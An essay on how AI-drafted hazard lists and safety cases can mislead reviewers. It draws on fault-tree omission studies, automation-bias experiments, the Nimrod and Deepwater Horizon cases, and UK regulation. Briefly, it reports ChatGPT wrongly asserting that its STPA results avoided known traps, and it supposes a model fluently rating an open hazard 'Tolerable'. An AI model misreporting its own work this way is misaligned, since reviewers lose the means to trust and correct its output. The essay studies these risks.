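### A car that won't start

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reprints the figures from an experiment, published in 1978, on how well people notice omissions. College students saw a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 trips delayed by a starting failure belonged to each branch. Two other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. The researchers warned every group that the named branches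 probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

Students with the full tree attributed 7.8% of the failures to "other" and a combined 39.0% to the starting system, ignition and mischief. A group whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have attributed about 46.8% to "other", but it attributed only 14.0%.

| Who saw the tree | Branches removed | People | Given to "other" | Should have been |
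|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | None | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

A flat battery is one of the first causes most drivers would think of, and students with the full tree attributed 26.4% of starting failures to the battery. But the group whose tree had no battery branch attributed only 22.7% to everything missing from the tree, including the battery. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. If hazard lists work the same way, a list with gaps could make a system look safer as well as fully analysed.

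The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and they adjusted more than the students did. With the same three branches removed, the students moved 6.2 of the 39.0 missing percentage points into "other", or 16%, while the mechanics moved 15.5 of 38.1, or 41%. That difference is a little larger than Slovic and colleagues suggest when they describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. The groups of mechanics were small, so the 41% is rough, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased and still didn't adjust completely.

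Psychologists disagree about why this happens. Slovic and colleagues argue that people don't think of causes they aren't shown. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two other explanations, that people are unsure which heading a missing cause belongs under, and that they find the tree credible, presumably trusting whoever drew it to have included what matters. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) adds that people drift towards giving every listed category an equal share, and reports this even among top experts in decision analysis. That drift can't fully explain the results here. An equal split over the four categories of a pruned tree would give "other" 25%, so someone who drifted from 46.8% towards an equal split would still give it more than 25%. All three groups with pruned trees gave it less.

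Hazard reviewers might do worse than the students in this experiment, who had a warning and a row for "other". Most hazard lists have neither. But the researchers asked for percentages and never told anyone to look for missing branches, so a reviewer with instructions to search might do better.

In *Decision Making*, a later chapter on the design and operation of space stations, Fischhoff writes that people who overlook options think they have analysed the problem more thoroughly than they have. Fischhoff also suggests that experts think much like everyone else unless they have had prompt, clear feedback on their judgments. A mechanic who blames the battery finds out the same afternoon whether that was right, but a hazard analyst may wait ten years to learn that a list had a gap, or never learn it.

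Engineers can also be badly wrong about how much they know. Slovic and colleagues describe seven internationally known geotechnical engineers who predicted the height at which an embankment would make the clay beneath it fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the actual height, but none of the seven ranges did. If the ranges were well-judged and independent, all seven would miss less than 1% of the time. A reviewer's confidence that a list is complete probably deserves caution too.

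### What length and neatness used to show

Before language models, a long, tidy hazard table was fairly good evidence that a team had searched for hazards, because writing 200 HAZOP rows meant spending days with the drawings. A reviewer may still take length as a sign of thoroughness for that reason, but Liang and Sin's system writes that many rows in 20 minutes.

Neat formatting can mislead in the same way, since a model that fills every cell of a table leaves no blanks to show where work remains. Fluent prose probably misleads reviewers too. They sometimes find a gap in the analysis when they stop to work out what a clumsy sentence means, and fluent prose gives them less reason to stop.

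This account is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) asserts that fluent explanations make a model's advice seem more credible but does not measure the effect. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research on office work in which fluent help from a language model made people feel they understood a great deal when they had learned the least. Neither paper compares a tidy hazard table with a rough one that has the same content.

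### Following the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. *Trusting the Tool* explains that it leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. A reviewer makes an error of commission by approving FLAGPT's wrong gate for the air-conditioning packs, and an error of omission by never thinking of the thermometer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people made both kinds of error in aviation and monitoring tasks with older, non-AI automation.

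Recent experiments mostly measure errors of commission, which are easier to study because researchers can plant a wrong answer and count who accepts it. The results vary a lot with the people and the task. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice on an easy identification task about 8% of the time, and members of the public about 18%. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people who labelled data with the help of AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong one if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Adding a missing hazard takes far more effort than correcting an existing row.

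In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists abandoned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments (7%) after seeing a wrong one from an AI. They reversed their judgment in only 67 assessments overall, so more than half of the reversals were for the worse. Time pressure didn't make these harmful reversals more frequent, but it did make the resulting errors larger.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone and then again after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 correct ones.

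Chanda and colleagues then looked at the 48 decisions in which the physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. Physicians kept the correct answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the cited sources supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The physicians rated the sources themselves, and someone already half persuaded by an answer may read its sources generously, so the citations may not have caused all of the difference. Still, a hazard table that cites a standard in every row could plausibly have a similar effect on reviewers.

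Experts doing their own jobs seem less susceptible to automation bias than these numbers might suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that didn't find the bias had experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Three studies did find it under those conditions, but their evidence was much weaker.

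Reviewing a hazard list is a safety engineer's own job, so the survey gives some grounds for optimism. But the cadets, data labellers, pathologists and dermatologists were not safety engineers. The experiments with the clearest numbers also measured how people respond to an answer they are shown, not how often they fail to think of something the machine left out.

### Twenty-nine developers

An experiment on code review comes closer. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and had 29 developers do 72 reviews. For some reviews, the developers started from scratch. For others, they started from a GPT-4 review, which they could edit, cut or extend. For a third set, they received a review that identified every planted fault, which the researchers had written themselves but told the developers was automatic.

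Developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 had raised. They mostly focused on the places that the supplied review discussed, while those without a review commented on widely varying parts of the code. Developers with GPT-4's review reported more minor issues than those working alone, but no greater number of serious ones. They saved no time and felt no more confident. Even the complete review saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

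This is the narrowing of attention that would lead a hazard reviewer to miss the thermometer. If reviewers spend some of the same total time understanding the supplied comments, they have less left for the rest of the code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites the experiment as a caution against trusting such reviews too much. However, the developers with GPT-4's review didn't find fewer serious issues either. The draft seems to have roughly made up for whatever they lost by searching less. The 89% is also ambiguous, since developers should keep correct comments.

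A narrower search misses more when the model's findings overlap less with a person's. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 code changes that people had already reviewed. It raised only 10% of the points that the human reviewers had made, along with many others, of which about 40% were meaningful. A reviewer who considered only ChatGPT's comments would have missed most of what people found, although some of those comments identified real problems that the human reviewers had missed.

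### The expert who supervises the model

John Thomas gives a more detailed account of how a reviewer of hazard analyses might go wrong. After the satellite session, he applied STPA to the interaction between ChatGPT and the human facilitator, an STPA expert who guides people through the method. He treated the facilitator as the controller and ChatGPT as the controlled process. The facilitator sends instructions, corrections and acceptance, and ChatGPT returns results, conclusions from its own review, and assurances. One unsafe control action is the facilitator accepting incorrect or incomplete results, and Thomas worked out why a competent expert might do that.

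One reason is that when many results arrive quickly, the facilitator may fall back on heuristics, such as flagging the errors people usually make and then looking for the next entry with an obvious flaw. This catches many errors in the listed entries, but it can't catch a missing hazard because there is no entry to check.

ChatGPT's errors also differ from the ones facilitators have learned to recognise over years of teaching. A student's mistake usually has a reason behind it, which the facilitator can ask about. Once the student understands, they tend to fix related mistakes too, including some the facilitator overlooked. ChatGPT corrected each flagged phrase, which looks like progress, but it did not fix related mistakes, so anything a facilitator misses is likely to stay in the analysis.

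Reviewers can also be misled when a model lists common mistakes. ChatGPT can accurately list the traps in the *STPA Handbook* and then wrongly state that its results avoid them. A model with the handbook in its prompt can produce this list by repeating the text, without applying any of it. A facilitator who takes the list as a sign of understanding, as a teacher reasonably would with a student, will stop looking for omissions too early.

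Thomas adds that most of ChatGPT's incorrect results would probably seem reasonable to people without STPA training, so the team and its managers could believe the exercise had worked. Pairing a person with a model could then combine the weaknesses of both. Thomas inferred these possible causes from one case and did not measure how often they affect facilitators. Thomas noticed the errors in the satellite session, but had co-written the handbook and could compare the results with hazards earlier analysts had found, and few reviewers of a new system have either advantage.

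### The competence shadow

Siddique (2026) expresses similar worries as a formula in *The Competence Shadow*. The "shadow" is the way an AI-written analysis narrows an engineer's reasoning, so that the engineer never considers hazards outside the AI's competence. Siddique describes four mechanisms and gives each a number representing the share of the reviewer's ability that remains.

| Mechanism | Effect on the reviewer | Share remaining |
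|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | The draft's categories make other kinds of hazard harder to think of | 0.8 |
| Attention allocation | Most of the effort goes on checking entries | 0.3 |
| Confidence asymmetry | The reviewer doubts and drops hazards that the draft lacks | 0.7 |
| Time compression | Managers shorten the schedule because the draft took minutes | 0.6 |

In the care home, a reviewer given a draft organised by component failures would see the problem as one of broken parts and spend most of the afternoon checking them. If the reviewer did think of the thermometer's position, they might assume that a system trained on thousands of analyses would have mentioned it, and not pursue it.

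Let q_AI be the share of all hazards that the AI finds, and q_h the share that a person working alone would find. The model assumes that the reviewer keeps every real hazard on the draft. The reviewer also finds some of the hazards that the draft missed, but at a rate reduced by all four mechanisms:

share found = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × q_h)

With Siddique's example values of 0.65 for the AI and 0.85 for the person, this gives:

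0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85) = 0.68

Out of 100 hazards, the draft contains 65 and the reviewer adds three, so the finished list has 68. The same person working without AI would have found 85. If the draft had no effect on the reviewer's ability to find hazards, the finished list would have had about 95, because the reviewer would have found about 30 of the 35 missing hazards instead of three.

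Siddique assumed these numbers, calling them illustrative and acknowledging that no standard way to measure them exists. He cites related evidence, such as a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI help lowered 758 consultants' performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. This evidence supports the direction of the effect but doesn't provide a value for any of the four factors.

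The result is not very sensitive to the exact values of the four factors. For the draft-first list to match the person alone, the reviewer would have to find 20 of the 35 missing hazards, which requires about 67% of their usual ability. Siddique's factors leave 10%. The 0.3 for attention is probably too low, because it would be right only if 30% of the searching time found 30% of the hazards, and people usually find the easy ones first. Raising it to 0.6 and removing the time pressure leaves 34%, still well below the 67% needed.

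The gap between the person and the AI matters much more. If the person alone would find 0.70 of the hazards instead of 0.85, the draft-first result is 0.67, so there is almost no loss. If the AI is at least as good as the person, the formula can't produce a loss, because the reviewer starts from the AI's list and removes no real hazards. The prediction of serious harm therefore depends on the person being much better than the model at finding hazards, which Siddique also assumed.

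### Corrections to the model

The paper states that the AI must find at least 0.74 of the hazards for a draft-first review to be as good as the person alone. Its own formula gives a higher figure. With the assumed factors, the reviewer finds a share r = 0.1008 × 0.85 = 0.0857 of the hazards that the draft missed. Setting the result equal to q_h and solving for q_AI gives:

q_AI = (q_h − r) / (1 − r) = (0.85 − 0.0857) / (1 − 0.0857) ≈ 0.84

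A company that relied on the printed threshold could adopt an AI that finds 74% of the hazards. On Siddique's assumptions, using it would lower the share of hazards in the finished list from 85% to 76%.

The paper's comparison of ways of working also has a flaw. It sets the draft-first result of 0.68 against 0.88 for independent analysis, in which people and the AI each write a list without seeing the others' and a lead analyst merges them. But the first figure assumes one reviewer and the second assumes three analysts. With k analysts, Siddique uses this formula for independent work:

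share found = 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.15^k × 0.35

The 0.15 and 0.35 are the shares that each person and the AI miss. The product 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 represents the blind spots everyone shares. Using the same number of people on both sides makes the comparison fairer.

| | One person | Three people |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's draft comes first | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Everyone works independently | 0.84 | 0.88 |

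Independent work still does better, by 15 or 16 percentage points instead of 20. The extra people account for the rest of the published gap.

The team's figure of 0.84 is also lower than the 0.85 for the same person with no AI. That makes no sense, because merging a second list into the first can't remove hazards from it. The discrepancy arises because the formula subtracts the 0.12 for shared blind spots from the team's result but not from the person's. Applying it to both would put the person alone at about 0.78, and the AI would add nearly seven points.

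Siddique also considers having the person write a list first and then ask the AI what is missing. With a single analyst, this approach scores 0.90, the best result in the paper, but its formula has no deduction for shared blind spots or time pressure, so the score isn't comparable with the others. *Trusting the Tool* gives the idea some independent support, citing research in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation if they had to decide before seeing it.

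A medical trial suggests that the order may matter less than Siddique expects. As *AI Consilium* (2026) reports, Everett and colleagues had doctors use an AI's opinion either before or after forming their own, and both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. But a diagnosis differs from a hazard list because a symptom that doesn't fit the diagnosis can show the doctor that something is missing, while an unlisted hazard may give no sign until it causes an accident.

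### Errors that make people think

Flawed output may also help reviewers. Diemert and Weber found that ChatGPT's wrong reasons sometimes led them to new insights. Raeisdanaei and colleagues argue that a model can help engineers overcome confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that a design works as they expect. An engineer who designed the hot-water system may never question the thermometer, and even a silly entry about it could prompt them to reconsider it.

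Both effects could be real, and existing studies don't show which is larger. Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers analyse hazards under each way of working. Such a study could adapt the method of the pruned fault trees. Researchers would take a system whose hazards they know well from accident records and a long expert analysis, then delete ten of those hazards from a model's draft. They would randomly assign safety engineers to work alone, to start from the draft, or to write their own list before seeing the draft. Everyone would have the same number of hours.

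The study would mainly measure how many of the ten deleted hazards each group finds. Suppose engineers working alone find six. Siddique's factors, without the one for time pressure, predict that engineers who start from the draft will find one. If flawed drafts mainly provoke thought, those engineers should find more than six. If engineers' scores typically vary by about two hazards, 20 people per group would be plenty to detect a fall from six to one, but detecting a difference of one hazard would take about 63 per group. The researchers should also count the hazards on each finished list, because a group that starts from a draft could miss more of the deleted hazards and still have better coverage.

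A few variations would separate the explanations. Giving some engineers the same draft as rough notes instead of a finished table would show whether neat formatting matters. Giving another group only 60% of the hours would test the effect of a shorter schedule. To test whether errors make engineers think, the researchers could add a wrong cause beside a deleted hazard. In the care home's list, they might delete the entry about the thermometer's position and add one saying the thermometer is faulty. Some engineers would inspect the thermometer, find it working, and notice that it is in the wrong place. Others would recommend a new thermometer without noticing the problem with its position.

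## How a shallow list misleads later safety decisions

Suppose the reviewers never think of the thermometer, and the care home adopts the list without it. Every later stage of the safety work then starts from an incomplete list. *Guidance on the Conduct of Hazard Identification* (2010), from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, divides the work into seven steps: describe the system, identify hazards and their consequences, estimate severity, estimate likelihood, evaluate the risk, set safety requirements, and present the evidence in a safety case. If the team misses a hazard at the second step, the remaining five steps will omit it too.

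### One missing row

| Stage | With the hazard on the list | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirement | The controller must respond to the temperature in the tank. | The controller must respond to its thermometer. |
| Design | The installer puts the thermometer in the tank. | The thermometer stays in the outlet pipe. |
| Safeguard | A separate cut-out on the tank switches the heater off. | Nobody fits a cut-out. |
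| Test | A technician keeps the taps closed for eight hours, then measures the first water out. | A technician runs the tap at noon and measures the water. |
| Hazard log | The hazard has a row, an owner and a date for the next check. | There is no row. |
| Safety case | The home needs evidence that the tank can't overheat overnight. | Nobody asks for that evidence. |

The noon test may be worse than no test, because it gives the home a reassuring test record from conditions where the hazard can't occur. When the technician runs the tap, hot water flows past the thermometer, so the reading is correct and the system passes.

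The gap can also mislead people years later. Suppose the same company runs a second home with the same kind of tank, and the night staff there do the laundry. The washing machines keep water moving past the thermometer, so the tank doesn't overheat. A new manager wants to move the laundry to the daytime, checks the hazard log for anything that depends on doing it at night, and finds nothing. The manager makes the change, and the tank starts to overheat at night.

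### A true sentence about an unsafe system

Many safety cases rest partly on a sentence such as "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated". *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recounts that the safety researcher Tim Kelly uses this sentence as an example of a trap. Kelly objects that it refers readers to the hazard log for a mitigation argument that is often less straightforward than it sounds. The sentence can also mislead when every mitigation works, because it covers only the hazards that were identified.

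Let H be the set of real hazards, L the hazards on the list, and C the hazards that the safeguards control. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right.

The sentence claims: L ⊆ C

Safety requires: H ⊆ C

Controlling every hazard on the list means controlling every real hazard only if the list is complete. The hazard log can't establish this, because it contains only the hazards that were listed. Evidence of completeness has to come from how the search was done, such as who inspected the pipework, which incident records they read and whether they spoke to the night staff. Even a good search gives only partial assurance that the list is complete.

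The claim that every listed hazard has been controlled is also easier to make true with a shorter list, and it is trivially true of an empty one. If a home has controlled 29 of 30 listed hazards, the claim is false. Deleting the uncontrolled hazard from the list makes it true without changing anything in the building.

Some invented numbers show how much risk the list can miss. Suppose each of the 30 listed hazards now causes a serious injury once in 100,000 years. The thermometer hazard, which isn't on the list, causes a serious scald once in ten years, and only that rarely because staff usually run the tap before a resident does.

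Expected injuries a year from listed hazards: 30 × 0.00001 = 0.0003

Expected injuries a year from the unlisted hazard: 0.1

The list covers 0.3% of the home's risk, so halving every listed risk again, whatever the cost, would reduce the total by about 0.15%.

### Effort, procedures and time

Even among the hazards it contains, a list can lead people to spend money on the wrong ones. Haddon-Cave criticises military safety cases for giving minor, irrelevant hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Inflated ratings have the same effect. For example, the model's bunched scores reversed the order of the bursting tank and the slippery floor.

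Lee and colleagues found that models leaned towards procedural safeguards, which are easy to write down but depend on people carrying them out every time. A carer who remembers to test the water on 99 mornings out of 100 will forget about four times a year. A cut-out on the tank can also fail, but it doesn't depend on a carer being alert or familiar with the routine.

*When AI Writes the Safety Policy, Who Owns the Mistake?*, an EHS Today opinion article by Rick Tobin, who runs a safety-training company, gives an invented example from a factory. An old machine keeps jamming, and workers open a guard and reach inside to clear it. The safety manager asks an AI for a lockout procedure, the steps for shutting off and locking a machine's energy sources before anyone works on it. The AI's procedure has sensible steps and a quiz but omits the air pressure stored in this machine. Two months later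 a worker is seriously injured. Tobin recommends a properly reviewed procedure, which would help, but an engineer might first ask why the machine jams, or fit a guard that stays locked until the pressure has gone. The manager had already ruled out those options by asking for a procedure.

A fast draft can also lead managers to allow less time for the rest of the hazard review. Michigan Tech's *Proceed with Caution* (2026), a slide presentation on AI in safety documents, puts the time for compiling hazards at 5 to 10 days by hand and one day with AI, but gives no source for these figures. Suppose a five-day job consists of two days of writing and three days of examining the drawings and pipework and talking to the night staff. A model can save most of the two days of writing. A manager who allows one day for the whole job also cuts the other three, perhaps without realising that they were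 part of it. It would be better for experts to spend the saved time controlling hazards on site, as the slides suggest, but employers may not allow that.

Buyers may find it hard to reward careful work. One contractor might quote five days and visit the home at night, while another quotes one day and never leaves the office. Both deliver a neat hazard list with sixty rows, and the buyer can't easily tell which contractor looked at the pipework. If buyers then choose on price, the careful contractor has to cut the night visit or lose the work.

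### The Nimrod safety case

People wrote shallow safety documents long before chatbots. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry into the wider causes and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the review's executive summary, gives an overflow during air-to-air refuelling as the most likely source of the fuel. The fuel ignited on a hot-air duct in a bay beside a fuel tank. Engineers had created the danger in three stages, fitting the original duct in about 1969, an extra air-conditioning pack in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. No component had to break for the fire to start. In the later speech, Haddon-Cave put the temperature of the pipes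 at 400 degrees and noted that the bay had no fire suppression system.

The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team drew up the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. It cost more than £400,000, according to the review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

The fire hazard was on the list as Hazard H73, but BAE Systems left it both "Open" and "Unclassified", as it did 40% and 30% of the hazards respectively. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team then rated the outstanding hazards itself and marked H73 "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave judged plainly wrong.

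The Nimrod hazard list therefore did have a row for the hazard, but nobody had properly assessed the hazard, and an unfounded rating then closed an open question. The statement "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" would have been false of the Nimrod, and anyone who read the reports carefully could have discovered that.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. In the speech, he added that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, helped draw up the safety case and that few people there knew it existed. Like the care home's night staff, the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had knowledge that nobody asked for.

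### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

BP's 2009 oil spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses, sea otters and sea lions among the wildlife that a spill might affect, though none of them live there. It also named a wildlife expert who had died several years before BP submitted the plan. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf while drilling a well for BP. Eleven workers died and the well released millions of barrels of oil. The presidential commission on the disaster reported in 2011 that half of the plan's appendix on natural resources came from US government websites, apparently without any effort to check whether the material applied to the Gulf.

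At a congressional hearing in June 2010, Representative Edward Markey described the plans of BP and four other major oil companies as virtually identical and noted that three of the other four plans also mentioned walruses.

These spill plans had the same faults, although a spill plan is not a hazard analysis. The wildlife section fails the substitution test because it would have suited Alaska at least as well as the Gulf. Listing walruses probably did little harm in itself, but it was a sign that nobody had checked the page, which gave readers a reason to doubt the rest of the plan.

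### What language models change

Language models make safety documents much faster and cheaper to produce. The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years, while a model can write something that looks similar in an afternoon. Small firms that could never have paid £400,000 for a safety document can now have one. Some of them would probably do no analysis otherwise, and even a generic list may remind them of a hazard they had forgotten.

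The Nimrod case also shows that a safety document's cost and length were unreliable signs of thought even before language models. Haddon-Cave describes consultants who produced large volumes of paper about aircraft they might never have seen, partly to justify their invoices. Language models make such bad documents cheaper to produce and may improve their prose. Haddon-Cave's complaints included impenetrable length and obscure language, and a model can help with both if told to be brief.

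A more polished hazard list could hide useful warning signs. A current model would probably leave walruses out of a plan for the Gulf. It might also fill in the "Open" and "Unclassified" entries that showed the Nimrod analysis was unfinished. If asked to complete the table, it could mark H73 "Tolerable" in seconds, with a fluent justification. The ministry's team reached the same wrong answer by hand, but until then a careful reader could see the gap.

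Models don't give reviewers more hours to read. If QinetiQ's staff didn't read the reports on a four-year project, reducing the work of writing reports tenfold is unlikely to help. They also don't remove the wish to hear that a system is safe. Haddon-Cave wrote that the ministry's Nimrod team "outsourced its thinking", in that case to a contractor, and a team can do the same with a chatbot.

### Who is responsible

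In Great Britain, the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 require every employer to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks to its employees and to other people affected by its work, such as the residents of a care home. The employer must review the assessment if there is reason to suspect it is no longer valid, or after a significant change. Moving the laundry to the daytime could be such a change. An employer may hire a consultant or use a chatbot to write the assessment, but the duty stays with the employer.

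A risk assessment can be "suitable and sufficient" without being complete, because an employer might reasonably fail to foresee an obscure hazard. A generic list is probably harder to defend, because an assessment that would fit any building gives little evidence that anyone assessed the building in question.

HSE Network's *A look at the HSE’s regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports the approach to AI that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, set out in January 2026. HSE says that most of the law it enforces sets goals without prescribing how to meet them, so it applies whatever technology an employer uses, and that whoever creates a risk is best placed to manage it. The statement covers the risks of using AI at work but not risk assessments written by AI. But if the law doesn't prescribe a method, using a model doesn't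 in itself breach or fulfil the duty to assess risks. HSE plans to publish new guidance on AI in 2026/27 and to study how handing thinking over to AI affects people's performance in major-hazard industries.

Employers already use AI to help write risk assessments. For *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) collected 247 examples of AI use from HSE staff and an anonymous survey that ran from August to November 2024. The largest specific category was generating health and safety documents, including risk assessments, at 25.1% (about 62 examples). Some respondents also used AI to help with HAZOPs.

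That figure is a share of reported uses, and many respondents came through LinkedIn, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of employers write risk assessments with AI. Software sorted the examples into categories, with 87% accuracy on a sample of 100. The researchers removed 47 entries as invalid, some because the respondents only wanted to criticise AI.

One respondent reported that GPT-4 wrote safety documents with more than 90% accuracy. Managers checked the documents, and the company used GPT-4 only for low-risk tasks, but it planned to expand that use to real-time hazard detection within three years. The respondent didn't explain how anyone had measured the accuracy. If the figure refers only to the text that GPT-4 wrote, it doesn't account for hazards that GPT-4 left out. Other respondents worried that AI might fail to recognise hazards, that people might rely on it too much, and that workers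 might lose expertise.

### Warnings from practitioners

Tobin warns in EHS Today that the more serious risk is content that is "80% right, written confidently, and missing the 20% that matters most". The article gives no data for these numbers, which read as a figure of speech. The Michigan Tech slides, which cite the article, present them as an "80/20 Hazard Trap" in which documents are "80% correct" but lack the critical 20% of controls. A reader could easily mistake this for a measured error rate. It is unclear what the 80% is a percentage of, since the share of correct sentences in a draft can differ greatly from the share of hazards it covers. The slides also give a 15% rate of invented content for generic models, without a source.

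The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AI Safety Still Needs Human Review* also repeats the EHS Today warning, and quotes the association's policy director, Jacob Sargent, as saying that AI "does not transfer responsibility". These opinions are sensible, but the three publications share one article, so they aren't three independent findings. Tobin's company sells safety training and is a partner of EHS Today's education business, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

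The Safety Mag's *Shadow AI in EHS* raises a separate concern, that people who rely on AI to identify hazards get less practice at doing it themselves and may become worse at noticing when the AI is wrong. If that happens, an employer's review could weaken over several years even if its AI tool stayed the same. This too is opinion, but it is plausible and researchers could test it.

### Looking for a real case

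There is no widely known accident or prosecution in which investigators traced the harm to an AI-written hazard analysis, although a systematic search of court and accident records might find one. Tobin had good reason to cite such a case but invented the factory injury instead.

The real case in Tobin's article involves a small drug manufacturer in Michigan. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a US Food and Drug Administration warning letter dated 2 April, reported that the company had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records. Nobody had properly reviewed these documents, which the agency treated as a violation in itself. Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma 5.0* notes that, unlike earlier enforcement actions, the letter has a separate section on the inappropriate use of AI.

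The inspectors also found that the company had distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, that is, showing that the process reliably made what it should. The owner replied that she hadn't known the law required this because, in the letter's words, the AI agent "never told you it was required". Assuming that a step isn't required because a machine didn't mention it is a form of automation bias.

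The letter concerns production documents, not a hazard analysis, and it doesn't link the AI's output to any injury. The company had other problems too. Inspectors saw insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. FDA told the company that if it resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces for this work.

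The lack of a known accident linked to an AI-written hazard list is weak evidence that such lists are safe. Hazards can take years to cause harm. After an accident, investigators may find that the risk assessment omitted the hazard but not ask how the assessment was written. The employer may not know that AI was used, since Tobin points out that a vendor or consultant may have used it without the customer realising. An omission also leaves no odd phrase or false citation to suggest that a chatbot wrote the list.

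The lack of published accidents linked to AI-written hazard lists is only weak evidence that none have happened, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 1,000 sites have each relied on such a list for two years, and each list omits one hazard that causes a serious accident at its site once in 100 years. About 20 accidents would be expected in that time. If investigators discover and publish the AI's role in one accident out of 20, the expected number of published cases is one, and the chance of seeing none is about 37%. If each hazard causes an accident only once in 1,000 years, that chance rises to about 90%.

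These numbers are invented, but investigators could raise the one-in-20 rate by asking, after every serious accident, who or what drafted the risk assessment and who checked it on site. In 2026/27, HSE plans to consult on changes to Britain's accident-reporting regulations, which would be a chance to add these questions.
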